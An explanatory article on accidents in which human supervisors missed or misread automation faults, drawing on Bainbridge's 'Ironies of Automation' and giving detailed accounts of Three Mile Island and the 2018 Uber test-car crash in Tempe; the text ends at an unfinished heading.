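# Accidents in which human supervisors missed or misread automation faults

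## Supervising automation: how it works and the four accidents in outline

Many machines that once needed a person's continuous control, including nuclear power plants, airliners and some cars, now run by themselves most of the time while someone watches. A supervisor here is the person assigned to watch an automatic system and step in when needed, such as a reactor operator, an airline pilot, a test driver or a motorist using driver assistance. Sometimes the automatic system runs into trouble and the supervisor notices too late, misunderstands the problem or makes it worse. Well-documented examples are the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a series of crashes involving Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in Tesla's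 cars.

The term automation fault covers broken parts, bad input data, and situations that the designers did not provide for, even when every component works properly. A stricter usage would leave some of these out. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) concede that sensors and motors are arguably not part of the automation proper, but reply that people at the controls care about what the system does for them and so regard any loss of its support as a failure of the automation. They also count cases in which the hardware runs exactly as programmed and still works against its user. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, takes a broader view and places failures within a whole system of people and machines. Because a stuck valve and an unforeseen situation call for different remedies, the broad definition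 is useful only if the description of each case also identifies the kind of fault.

### From doing a task to watching it

A person who controls a machine by hand learns about its condition by controlling it. For example, a driver on a wet road feels the tyres slip while turning and corrects the steering. When automation does the steering, the driver gets much less of this feedback and has to judge the car's condition from displays, alarms and the view ahead, though most of the time nothing is wrong.

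In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that operators who ran industrial processes by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to form predictions and make decisions that would be useful later, as well as to learn the current readings. A supervisor who has to take over quickly from automation has had no such preparation, and at first acts on very little information.

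In a handover, control passes from the automation to the supervisor. Some handovers come with a warning, as when an autopilot disconnects and sounds an alert. In others, the automation keeps running without any warning, and the supervisor has to notice that it is going wrong and take over.

### The supervision chain

For a supervisor to catch a fault, five things have to hold:

1. The fault produces a sign, such as an alarm, an odd reading or a visible hazard ahead.
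2. The supervisor perceives the sign.
3. The supervisor understands what the automation is doing and what the sign means.
4. Enough time remains to act.
5. The supervisor acts correctly.

If any one step fails, the supervisor won't deal with the fault correctly. Problems in the early steps also make the later ones harder, because a faint sign takes longer to notice and a puzzling one takes longer to understand, leaving less time for the steps that follow.

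Automation can make the first step, noticing a fault, harder. Sudden, complete breakdowns are fairly easy to identify, but Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a slower failure by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, for example, a controller can hold the water level steady by opening the inlet further. The level reads normal until the inlet can open no further, and then it drops. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and should also monitor for unusual movements in the quantities they control. Adding alarms helps only partly, because a mass of flashing red lights confuses people.

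A supervisor can see a clear sign of a fault and still misunderstand it. Van Paassen and colleagues note that a driver-assistance system can be hard to follow because it uses radar, which provides different information from what the driver sees through the windscreen. Autopilots with many modes and complicated conditions for switching between them surprise pilots in a similar way.

Bainbridge matched the supervisor's role to the speed of the failure. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For failures that are faster than this but take more than a few seconds, heavily practised responses may give the person time to think. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and where engineers cannot provide one and the consequences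 of failure are unacceptable, she concluded that they should not build the process. An aircraft in flight is a hard case under this scheme because nobody can shut it down safely, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it.

The last link, correct action, sometimes means leaving the automation alone, because supervisors can do harm by stepping in when it is right.

### Bainbridge's ironies

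*Ironies of Automation* remains a standard explanation of why the chain is weak. It describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so try to remove the operator from the system. Bainbridge saw two ironies in this. The first is that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. The second is that designers who automate everything they can leave people with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

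Those leftover tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over needs manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator has trouble telling whether something is broken or their own last action was misjudged. Takeovers also tend to come when something is already wrong, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

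Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching alone does not replace that. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience.

Monitoring is also difficult in Bainbridge's account, because people cannot keep effective watch for long on a display where almost nothing happens. The task also has a logical problem. Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and with more information than a person can, and then ask a person to check those decisions as they happen. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the computer was installed because human judgement is inadequate for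 the task, it is unclear how useful that judgement is as a check. Bainbridge called the task impossible, and she also thought it a bad job because it was very boring yet carried great responsibility. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

The usual remedies have the same flaw. Requiring supervisors to keep a written log makes them look at the instruments, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Simulators help maintain skills, but they cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Employers train people to follow written procedures, then rely on them to work out what to do when the procedures don't cover a situation. Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which least often need human help, may need the largest investment in training,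 because their supervisors get so little practice in ordinary work.

*Ironies of Automation* is five pages long and is mainly an argument based on other people's experiments in process control and aviation. Its evidence on whether automation helps is mixed. In one comparison that Bainbridge cited, people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulation. She therefore concluded only that automating a task does not necessarily remove its difficulties. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the reasoning beyond automation to training, procedures and design. Engineers use all of these to suppress variation in what people do, but few of these methods would work without people who adapt when the plan does not fit the situation.

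### The four cases

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators believed that the valve had closed and that the system was filling up with water, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the core would not have been damaged if they had not cut the flow.

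On Air France 447, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to do without valid airspeed readings. One of the copilots then pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, found in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that the crew never understood that they were stalling.

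In Tempe, Uber was testing a car with an automated driving system, whose software and sensors performed every driving task on a mapped route while a test driver served as the safeguard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. The driver was looking down towards her phone.

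Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 driver assistance system, steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly and remains responsible for spotting hazards. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path. In the typical severe crash, Autopilot could not detect or respond to the situation and the driver was not paying attention.

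| Case | Date | Deaths | What was automated | What failed | First link to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 28 March 1979 | 0 | Reactor shutdown and emergency cooling | A relief valve stuck open | Sign: a light suggested that the valve had closed |
| Air France 447 | 1 June 2009 | 228 | Flight path, thrust and stall protection | Airspeed measurement | Understanding: the crew noticed the disconnection but did not diagnose the problem |
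| Uber test car, Tempe | 18 March 2018 | 1 | All driving on a mapped route | Recognition of a pedestrian and prediction of her path | Perception: the driver was not watching the road |
| Tesla Autopilot, frontal crashes | January 2018 to August 2023 | 14 | Steering and speed | Detection of, or response to, obstacles | Perception, in most cases probably |

*Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) lists no deaths or injuries at Three Mile Island, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island expected the radiation to cause either no additional cancers or too few to detect. The Tesla death count covers only the frontal crashes, 13 of which were fatal. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, 29 of them fatal, but set aside 15 of the fatal ones because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, Autopilot was irrelevant to the crash, or the evidence was unclear.

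The last column involves judgement. On Air France 447, no cockpit message clearly stated that the airspeed readings disagreed, so the sign was incomplete. But a pilot called out the loss of the speeds within seconds, so the decisive break was at understanding. In the Tesla crashes, vehicle logs often show late braking or none. That record could come from a driver who failed to perceive the obstacle, or from one who saw it but misunderstood the automation and expected the car to stop.

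The cases also differ in what the supervisor needed to do. At Three Mile Island the automatic cooling was working correctly, so the operators needed to leave it running. On Air France 447 the automation had disconnected, and someone had to fly the aircraft. In Tempe and in the frontal Tesla crashes the automation stayed in control and was heading for a collision, so the supervisor had to override it. Making people quicker to intervene would suit the road crashes but could have made matters worse at Three Mile Island.

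Bainbridge's argument fits some of the four accidents better than others. Her point about unpractised skill applies most directly to Air France 447, whose copilots had no in-flight training in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude. It does little to explain the Tempe crash, where the NTSB ruled out the driver's experience and knowledge of the system as factors. Her doubts about monitoring are more relevant there. The operators at Three Mile Island were badly prepared for a rare event, as she would have predicted, but the President's Commission on the accident attributed this to poor training and confusing procedures rather than to years of passive monitoring.

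In every case, the people responsible for the system had counted on the supervisor. Roger Mattson, a safety director at the US nuclear regulator, told the commission that the prevailing mindset had been that the operator was "a force for good" who could only add to safety. The BEA found that aviation's safety model always assumes that the crew can control the flight path at once and diagnose the problem quickly. The NTSB found that Uber's strategy assumed that the driver would be attentive and recognise a hazard in time. Tesla also relied on the driver, but concluded in a December 2023 recall filing that Autopilot's controls might, in certain circumstances, be insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision.

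## What the instruments showed: Three Mile Island, 1979

The Three Mile Island power station, on the Susquehanna River near Harrisburg, had two pressurised-water reactors, and the accident happened in the second. In this type of reactor, pumps push water, called the coolant, round a closed loop. The coolant picks up heat from uranium fuel rods in the reactor core and carries it to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater. The steam drives a turbine. The coolant has to stay liquid while very hot, so the plant holds it at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi). At that pressure, water boils at about 650°F (340°C). If enough coolant boils away to uncover the core, the fuel rods overheat, break open and release radioactive material.

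A tank called the pressuriser controls the pressure in the loop. At Three Mile Island it normally held 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it. The rest of the loop was full of liquid, so operators could use the water level in the pressuriser to judge how much coolant the system held. The relief valve was on top of this tank. If it stuck open, operators could close the block valve on the same line.

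### The first eight minutes

Four men were in charge of the plant in the early hours of 28 March 1979. William Zewe was the shift supervisor for both reactors, Fred Scheimann was the foreman for the second reactor, and Edward Frederick and Craig Faust were its control-room operators. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, and Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor, had trained them. All four held licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator.

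Scheimann was overseeing a crew clearing blocked resin from one of the machines that purify the feedwater. A faulty valve had let water leak into the air system that operates these machines' valves, which probably stopped the feedwater pumps. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of leak had occurred at least twice before. The first pump stopped at 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m.

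| Time after the first pump stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The safety system has shut down the turbine and generator |
| 3 to 8 seconds | Coolant heats up and expands; pressure reaches 2,255 psi and the relief valve opens |
| 8 seconds | Control rods drop into the core and stop the fission |
| 13 seconds | Pressure is down to 2,205 psi and the relief valve should close, but it sticks open |
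| 14 seconds | An operator notes that the emergency feedwater pumps are running, but closed valves block their water |
| 48 seconds | The pressuriser level, which had been falling, starts to rise |
| 1 minute 45 seconds | The steam generators boil dry |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically, at about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| 4 to 5 minutes | Frederick stops one injection pump and cuts the other to less than 100 gallons a minute |
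| 8 minutes | Faust opens the closed feedwater valves |

After fission stopped, radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of the earlier output, and the core needed a steady supply of water to carry it away.

The closed feedwater valves were a separate problem. Staff had shut them two days earlier for a routine test, and investigators could not establish whether someone forgot to reopen them or closed them again by mistake. Two lights on the control panel correctly showed they were shut. A yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The President's Commission judged that eight minutes without this water had no significant effect on the outcome, though it distracted the operators while they looked for the main fault.

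### The light for the relief valve

The relief valve opened when its solenoid, an electromagnet, received power, and should have closed when the power went off. A light on the control panel showed whether the solenoid had power. When the pressure fell, the power went off as designed, the light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut.

The valve's indicator light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The two matched when the valve worked, so the light was a good guide then. They could differ only if the valve stuck, which was when an operator needed to know its position. Watching the light more carefully would not have revealed this fault.

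An indicator connected to the relief valve itself would have shown the crew that the valve was open. They might still have missed it, since they overlooked the feedwater valve lights for eight minutes even though those lights showed the valves' true positions. But the relief valve stayed open for more than two hours, so the crew would have had far longer to notice a correct light.

Written instructions did little to make up for the light. The President's Commission found that the emergency procedure for a relief valve stuck open did not state that the plant would keep losing coolant until someone closed the block valve.

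### Why the level rose while coolant escaped

Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. As coolant and steam escaped through the relief valve, the pressure in the loop dropped until the remaining coolant could boil. The NRC's *Reactor Primary System Behavior from Four to Twenty Hundred March 28, 1979*, an analysis of the plant's recorded data, found that after the first few minutes the system settled at about 1,100 psi and 556°F. Water at 1,100 psi boils at almost exactly that temperature.

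Steam at that pressure takes up nearly 20 times as much room as the same weight of water. Bubbles forming in the reactor and its pipes therefore pushed water into the pressuriser, and the level gauge there rose even though the plant was losing water. The level was a fair measure of the total water only when the loop's only steam was at the top of the pressuriser, as in normal running.

In the first five minutes the level rose from 158 inches to 400, the top of the range. Steam may not have caused all of that rise. The President's Commission attributed the early part to two other causes. The operators had started a pump to make up for the coolant's shrinkage, and it was adding more water than the relief valve was letting out. Then the steam generators ran dry, and the coolant warmed up again and expanded. The commission put the start of boiling between five and six minutes into the accident,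 shortly after Frederick had cut the emergency injection. The NRC's analysts thought some boiling had probably occurred in the core before then, because the level had risen so fast. If the commission's timing is right, steam did not prompt the decision to cut the injection, but it kept the level high afterwards and so made the decision look correct.

The operators gave the level so much weight because they had been trained to keep the system from "going solid", which happens when water fills the whole loop, including the pressuriser, and leaves no cushion of steam. Water hardly compresses, so pressure in a solid system is hard to control and can damage the equipment. Frederick told the commission that the fast-rising level had led him to believe "that the high pressure injection was excessive". Later, with the level still high, the operators began draining coolant through another line, the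 let-down system, which made the shortage worse.

Over the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons left the loop through the relief valve and the let-down line. That was more than a third of the loop's capacity, lost at an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps could supply three times that rate, enough to keep the core covered even with the relief valve open, but the reduced flow replaced less than a third of the water being lost.

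The pressure reading contradicted the level reading. When a system is overfilling, its pressure should rise, and here it was falling. The President's Commission held that falling pressure, together with a coolant temperature that stayed constant after the injection began, should have clearly alerted the operators to a leak. That is fair as physics, but it was a lot to expect of the crew. The control room displayed pressure and temperature separately, and nothing on the panels directly indicated that the combination meant boiling. Operators had to make the comparison themselves, within minutes, and against a training rule about the level.

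People who arrived later and were under less immediate pressure had the same trouble. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent for technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45 a.m. He testified that he had never seen the pressuriser level reach the top of the range while pressure was low. The operators said they had not met this combination either, at the plant or in simulator training. Kunder recognised that the readings were strange but did not infer that the relief valve was open.

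### Other signs of the leak

The escaping coolant left traces in several places. It ran down a discharge pipe into a drain tank on the floor of the containment building, the reinforced-concrete structure around the reactor. When the tank filled, water spilled into the sump, a collecting pit at the bottom of the building. At 4:15 a.m. the pressure in the tank burst a safety disc, and more water poured onto the floor.

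| Sign | Where people could find it | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge pipe far above its normal temperature | Temperature readings, with alarms logged on the alarm printer | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening, and an existing leak |
| High water in the sump, from 4:11 a.m. | An alarm, an instrument in the neighbouring auxiliary building and the control-room computer | Water of unknown origin |
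| High neutron count, from 4:20 a.m. | Instruments measuring neutrons inside the core | Not recognised as a sign of steam in the core |
| Rising temperature and pressure in the containment building | Building instruments | A need for cooling, so they turned on the fans |
| Violent vibration of the coolant pumps, from just after 5:00 a.m. | The pumps themselves | A threat to the pumps and pipes |

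The pipe temperature was the most direct of these signs, because hot fluid was passing through the relief valve straight into the pipe. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve. Another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. Zewe remembered readings of around 230°F during the accident, and the recorded temperatures reached 285°F.

He had two reasons for discounting them. The relief valve or one next to it had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe was always hot. Logs from before the accident showed about 198°F, and he recalled occasions when it had been just over 200°F. He also knew that the relief valve had opened briefly at the start, and he expected the pipe to take a while to cool. Both reasons were sensible, but the plant had been running with a reading well above the 130°F limit in its own procedure. A high temperature alone could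 therefore no longer show whether a valve was leaking slightly or wide open. Someone had to check exactly how high the temperature was and whether it was falling.

Frederick took a call from the auxiliary building reporting more than six feet of water in the sump, and he confirmed the figure on the control-room computer. He did not know where the water had come from and worried that it might be radioactive, so he sensibly recommended turning off the pumps that were sending it out of the containment building. Staff stopped them at about 4:39 a.m., by which time they may have moved as much as 8,000 gallons. Frederick had by then realized that a large amount of water was in the wrong place, but he did not connect it with the relief valve, which he believed was shut.

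The President's Commission found that some key indicators for this accident were hard to get at because they were on the back of the control panel. Other instruments went off scale because they were not designed to track an accident.

### A hundred alarms and a late printer

More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the control room had no way to silence the trivial ones so that the important ones stood out. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust told the commission, adding that it gave the operators no useful information. Each alarm was presumably correct about the quantity it measured, but the operators struggled to work out which few mattered, and even a routine turbine shutdown sets off many alarms.

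A computer printer listed the alarms in order, including those for the temperature of the discharge pipe. The list might have helped the crew reconstruct what had happened, but the President's Commission found that the printer fell more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point, losing part of the record. The delay made the list of little use to operators deciding what to do next, although it was still useful to investigators.

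Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, recognised the danger of too many alarms during the design stage but did not resolve the problem. It never systematically examined how well the control room would work in a serious accident. After an incident at the same reactor in April 1978, one of its operators complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility took no corrective action.

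### The coolant pumps and the block valve

The core was probably undamaged for the first hour and 40 minutes, because the pumps were still driving a mixture of water and steam through it that carried off enough heat. But the steam made the pumps shake badly, so the operators followed their training and turned off two at 5:14 a.m. and the other two at 5:41.

When the flow stopped, the steam and water separated. According to the NRC's reconstruction, the water in the reactor was at about the top of the core just after the last pumps stopped, and over the next 20 minutes or so it fell until it covered less than half of the core. No gauge showed this level, so the analysts inferred it from changes in the neutron count. They estimated that the hottest fuel rods passed 3,500°F about 35 minutes after the pumps stopped, at roughly 6:15 a.m.

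By these figures, the crew had more than an hour and a half to act. The first usable signs came within minutes of 4:00 a.m., and closing the block valve or restoring full injection would probably have prevented serious damage at any time until the last pumps stopped. The operators were awake, busy and looking at their instruments throughout, so neither inattention nor lack of time explains the outcome.

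The block valve was finally closed at 6:22 a.m., but the evidence conflicts on whose idea it was. Shortly after 6:00, Kunder was on a telephone call with two managers from the utility and Leland Rogers, Babcock & Wilcox's site representative. Rogers testified that he asked whether the block valve was shut, that Kunder did not know and sent someone to find out, and that the answer came back that it was shut. His account does not make clear whether the valve was already closed or someone closed it because he had asked.

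Frederick gave two other explanations. In one, a shift supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the valve. In the other, Frederick and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. These could both be true if the supervisor suggested it and the crew agreed because they had no better idea. The President's Commission established that the operators closed the valve, but not whose idea it was or whether that person had worked out that the relief valve was stuck.

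The crew did not turn the emergency injection back up for almost another hour, for reasons the commission could not explain. The delay suggests that the control room as a whole still had not understood the leak, because anyone who realised that coolant had been pouring out for more than two hours would have wanted to replace it at once.

The plant did not record the position of the block valve, so the time of closing is partly an inference. The NRC's analysts estimated 6:20 a.m. instead of 6:22, based on the pressure in the containment building and the temperature alarms on the discharge pipe. They also put the two shutdowns of the coolant pumps at 5:12 and 5:40, a minute or two earlier than the President's Commission did. These differences mean little because the analysts could place events on most of the paper charts only to within about three minutes, and two of the plant's data systems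 had clocks that disagreed by about a minute at the start and ran at different speeds.

One discrepancy is harder to attribute to the clocks. The coolant pressure chart shows the long fall ending at about 6:12 and a fairly rapid rise under way at least four minutes before the time the analysts gave for the valve closing. They noted the gap but did not explain it. It does not affect the main finding that the relief valve was open to the system for about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

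### After the leak stopped

Closing the valve stopped the loss through the relief line, but coolant was still leaving through the let-down system, and the core was still short of water. By 6:48 a.m., as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have been uncovered. At 6:54 the operators restarted one coolant pump. The NRC's analysts thought the surge of water probably shattered fuel rods that heat had already made brittle, and that the burst of steam sharply raised the pressure. The pump soon began to vibrate again, and the crew stopped it after 19 minutes.

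Radiation readings were rising throughout the plant by then. Kunder and Zewe declared a site emergency shortly before 7:00, and Gary Miller, the station manager, raised it to a general emergency at 7:24. At about 7:20 the operators turned on high-pressure injection, but they kept it at high flow for only 18 minutes.

Some people at the plant may have understood the situation well before its managers acted on it. Bruce Babbitt, the governor of Arizona and a member of the President's Commission, wrote in a separate statement that technicians who took temperature readings that morning seemed to have realized within a few hours that the core had been uncovered. They told supervisors at the plant. Babbitt did not know how far up the information went, only that it never reached the state officials considering an evacuation. If he was right, part of the failure was poor communication, which better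 instruments alone would not have fixed.

### Operator error and what lay behind it

Other investigations had already named operator error as the fundamental cause of the accident. The President's Commission accepted the facts behind this view and called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. But it did not accept operator error as an explanation of the accident, because that left open why trained and licensed people had turned the cooling down.

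The commission first cited training, which it called "greatly deficient". Operators had learned to run the plant in normal conditions and to respond quickly to expected emergencies, but even the senior ones did not understand the plant well enough to make sense of conflicting readings. Operators could interpret the written procedures for this kind of accident as instructions to do what the crew did. The control room might have been adequate for normal operation, but it was seriously deficient in an accident. The commission's members disagreed about whether control rooms needed complete modernisation, but all thought a few fairly cheap improvements would have helped the crew significantly.

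Other operators had already made the same mistake, which is the best evidence that the cause went beyond four individuals. In 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, interfered with emergency injection in similar circumstances. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company, 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, separately identified the danger more than a year before the accident. No new instructions reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

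One member of the commission, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, thought that its emphasis on people hid an important success. In a separate statement, he pointed out that the safety equipment had worked, apart from the stuck valve and some other faults, and that the containment building had held in nearly all of the radioactive material. He assigned primary responsibility for nuclear safety to the utility, shared to a large extent with the equipment suppliers and the plant's designers, and did not put the main blame on the operators. The NRC also hired a law firm to run an independent inquiry, which traced the problems more to the management of complex systems than to technical defects.

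The President's Commission linked many of these failings to a choice about which accidents to study. Regulators and manufacturers had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which leaves no time for human action. The equipment has to respond by itself, and engineers had analysed that response with great care. A small leak develops slowly and leaves more to the operators, but far less work had gone into preparing them for one or giving them displays that would help them recognise it. A major government-sponsored study of reactor safety had shown in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could do the same damage. American plants had since accumulated 400 reactor-years of operation, and the commission found that, on the study's figures, the industry should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within that time.

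## Not watching the road: the Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

The operators at Three Mile Island watched their instruments for more than two hours without recognising the leak, but the emergency in Tempe lasted less than six seconds. The car's supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down for most of it. She was a test driver for Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing self-driving cars. She sat behind the wheel of a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's automated driving system (ADS) while it drove itself round an 11.2-mile test route that included downtown Tempe.

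At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 the car was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road on foot from the car's left. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further north. Signs on the median prohibited pedestrians from crossing there, although a decorative brick pattern on the median looked like a path. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

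### How the software lost track of her

The ADS scanned the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and a goal that the ADS assigned based on the label. For example, the ADS usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the ADS changed the car's speed or course.

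The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from data that Uber supplied.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg for the first time |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the left lane | |
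| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering round her is no longer possible; software registers an emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

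The ADS reported no sensor or system failure. It first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away and tracked her until the impact. The automation fault was that the software could not interpret the situation.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, each time the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions. A single position cannot show which way something is moving, so after most changes the software predicted that she would stay where she was.

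The software's predictions were also wrong when it kept the same label for Herzberg. By 3.9 seconds before impact, it had classified her as a vehicle for 0.3 seconds and predicted that she would travel along the lane to the car's left, as a vehicle would, but she was walking across that lane. It made the same mistake at 2.5 seconds before impact, when it had labelled her a bicycle.

Labelling Herzberg a pedestrian would have solved only part of the problem, because the software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about why. In one passage it attributes the missing label to the lack of a crosswalk, but in another it accepts that the software could identify pedestrians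 and lacked only the ability to expect them to cross away from one.

Uber had good reason to expect people to cross between junctions. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Their training included practice with motorised dummies to help them look out for such pedestrians, but Uber had left this hazard out of the software.

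### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, meaning that the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or by increasing its braking faster than a set limit. The car was physically able to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, since police tests on that stretch of road measured average braking of about 9.

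In an emergency, the ADS went through these steps:

1. It held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, and the driver could take over. The car gave the driver no alert.
2. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
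3. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

In Tempe the car reached the third step 0.2 seconds before impact. It had slowed from 43 mph to about 40 during the pause, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because the car might otherwise make an extreme manoeuvre when the software detected a hazard that did not exist. The NTSB accepted that such a short pause may be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but it objected to combining the pause with a rule against emergency braking when a crash had become unavoidable.

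The pause also made the car less likely to brake hard afterward. An emergency already required more braking than Uber allowed, and after another second at speed the car would normally need even more. It could then brake hard only if the danger had eased during the pause.

Uber relied on the driver to handle emergencies, but the car gave no sound or light when one began. An immediate alert would probably have helped little in this crash, because Vasquez looked up about a second before impact anyway. A driver who looked down for longer, as she had earlier in the trip, would have needed it much more.

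### The Volvo's own emergency braking

The XC90 came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could respond to pedestrians. They worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's ADS took control. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two technical reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the two systems.

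After the crash, Volvo simulated what its own system would have done if it had been on. It ran 20 versions, varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle and assuming that the driver did nothing. Emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The car could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. The simulated warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, more than two seconds earlier than the alert from Uber's system.

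Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a steady pace. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But a separate track test by Thatcham Research, in the United Kingdom, supports the finding. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

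Vasquez may not have known that the Volvo system was off. According to Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*, her lawyers claimed in a court motion that Uber had told its drivers the system was always on. They linked this to a series of minor accidents as drivers left the garage, but did not explain why those accidents would lead Uber to mislead its staff.

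### Where the driver was looking

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez throughout the trip. The NTSB analysed her gaze during the 39 minutes on public roads before the crash. The car was moving for 31.5 of those minutes, and she spent 34 per cent of that time, nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on her first lap of the route, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the crash later happened.

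In the last three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times. Seven of these looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up about 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. Uber required drivers to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, but this saves time only if the driver has seen the hazard.

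Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night as the crash found that visibility was considerably better than in the video from the car's forward-facing cameras. Herzberg appears out of the dark in the video only about 2 seconds before impact, which gives the impression that nobody could have seen her in time. Four nights after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet from the point of impact. A driver on an ordinary trip, going faster and not looking for a pedestrian, might not see one from that far away. But Herzberg was only about 350 feet away when the radar first detected her, and nothing blocked the view from the driver's seat. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding.

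### What she was looking at

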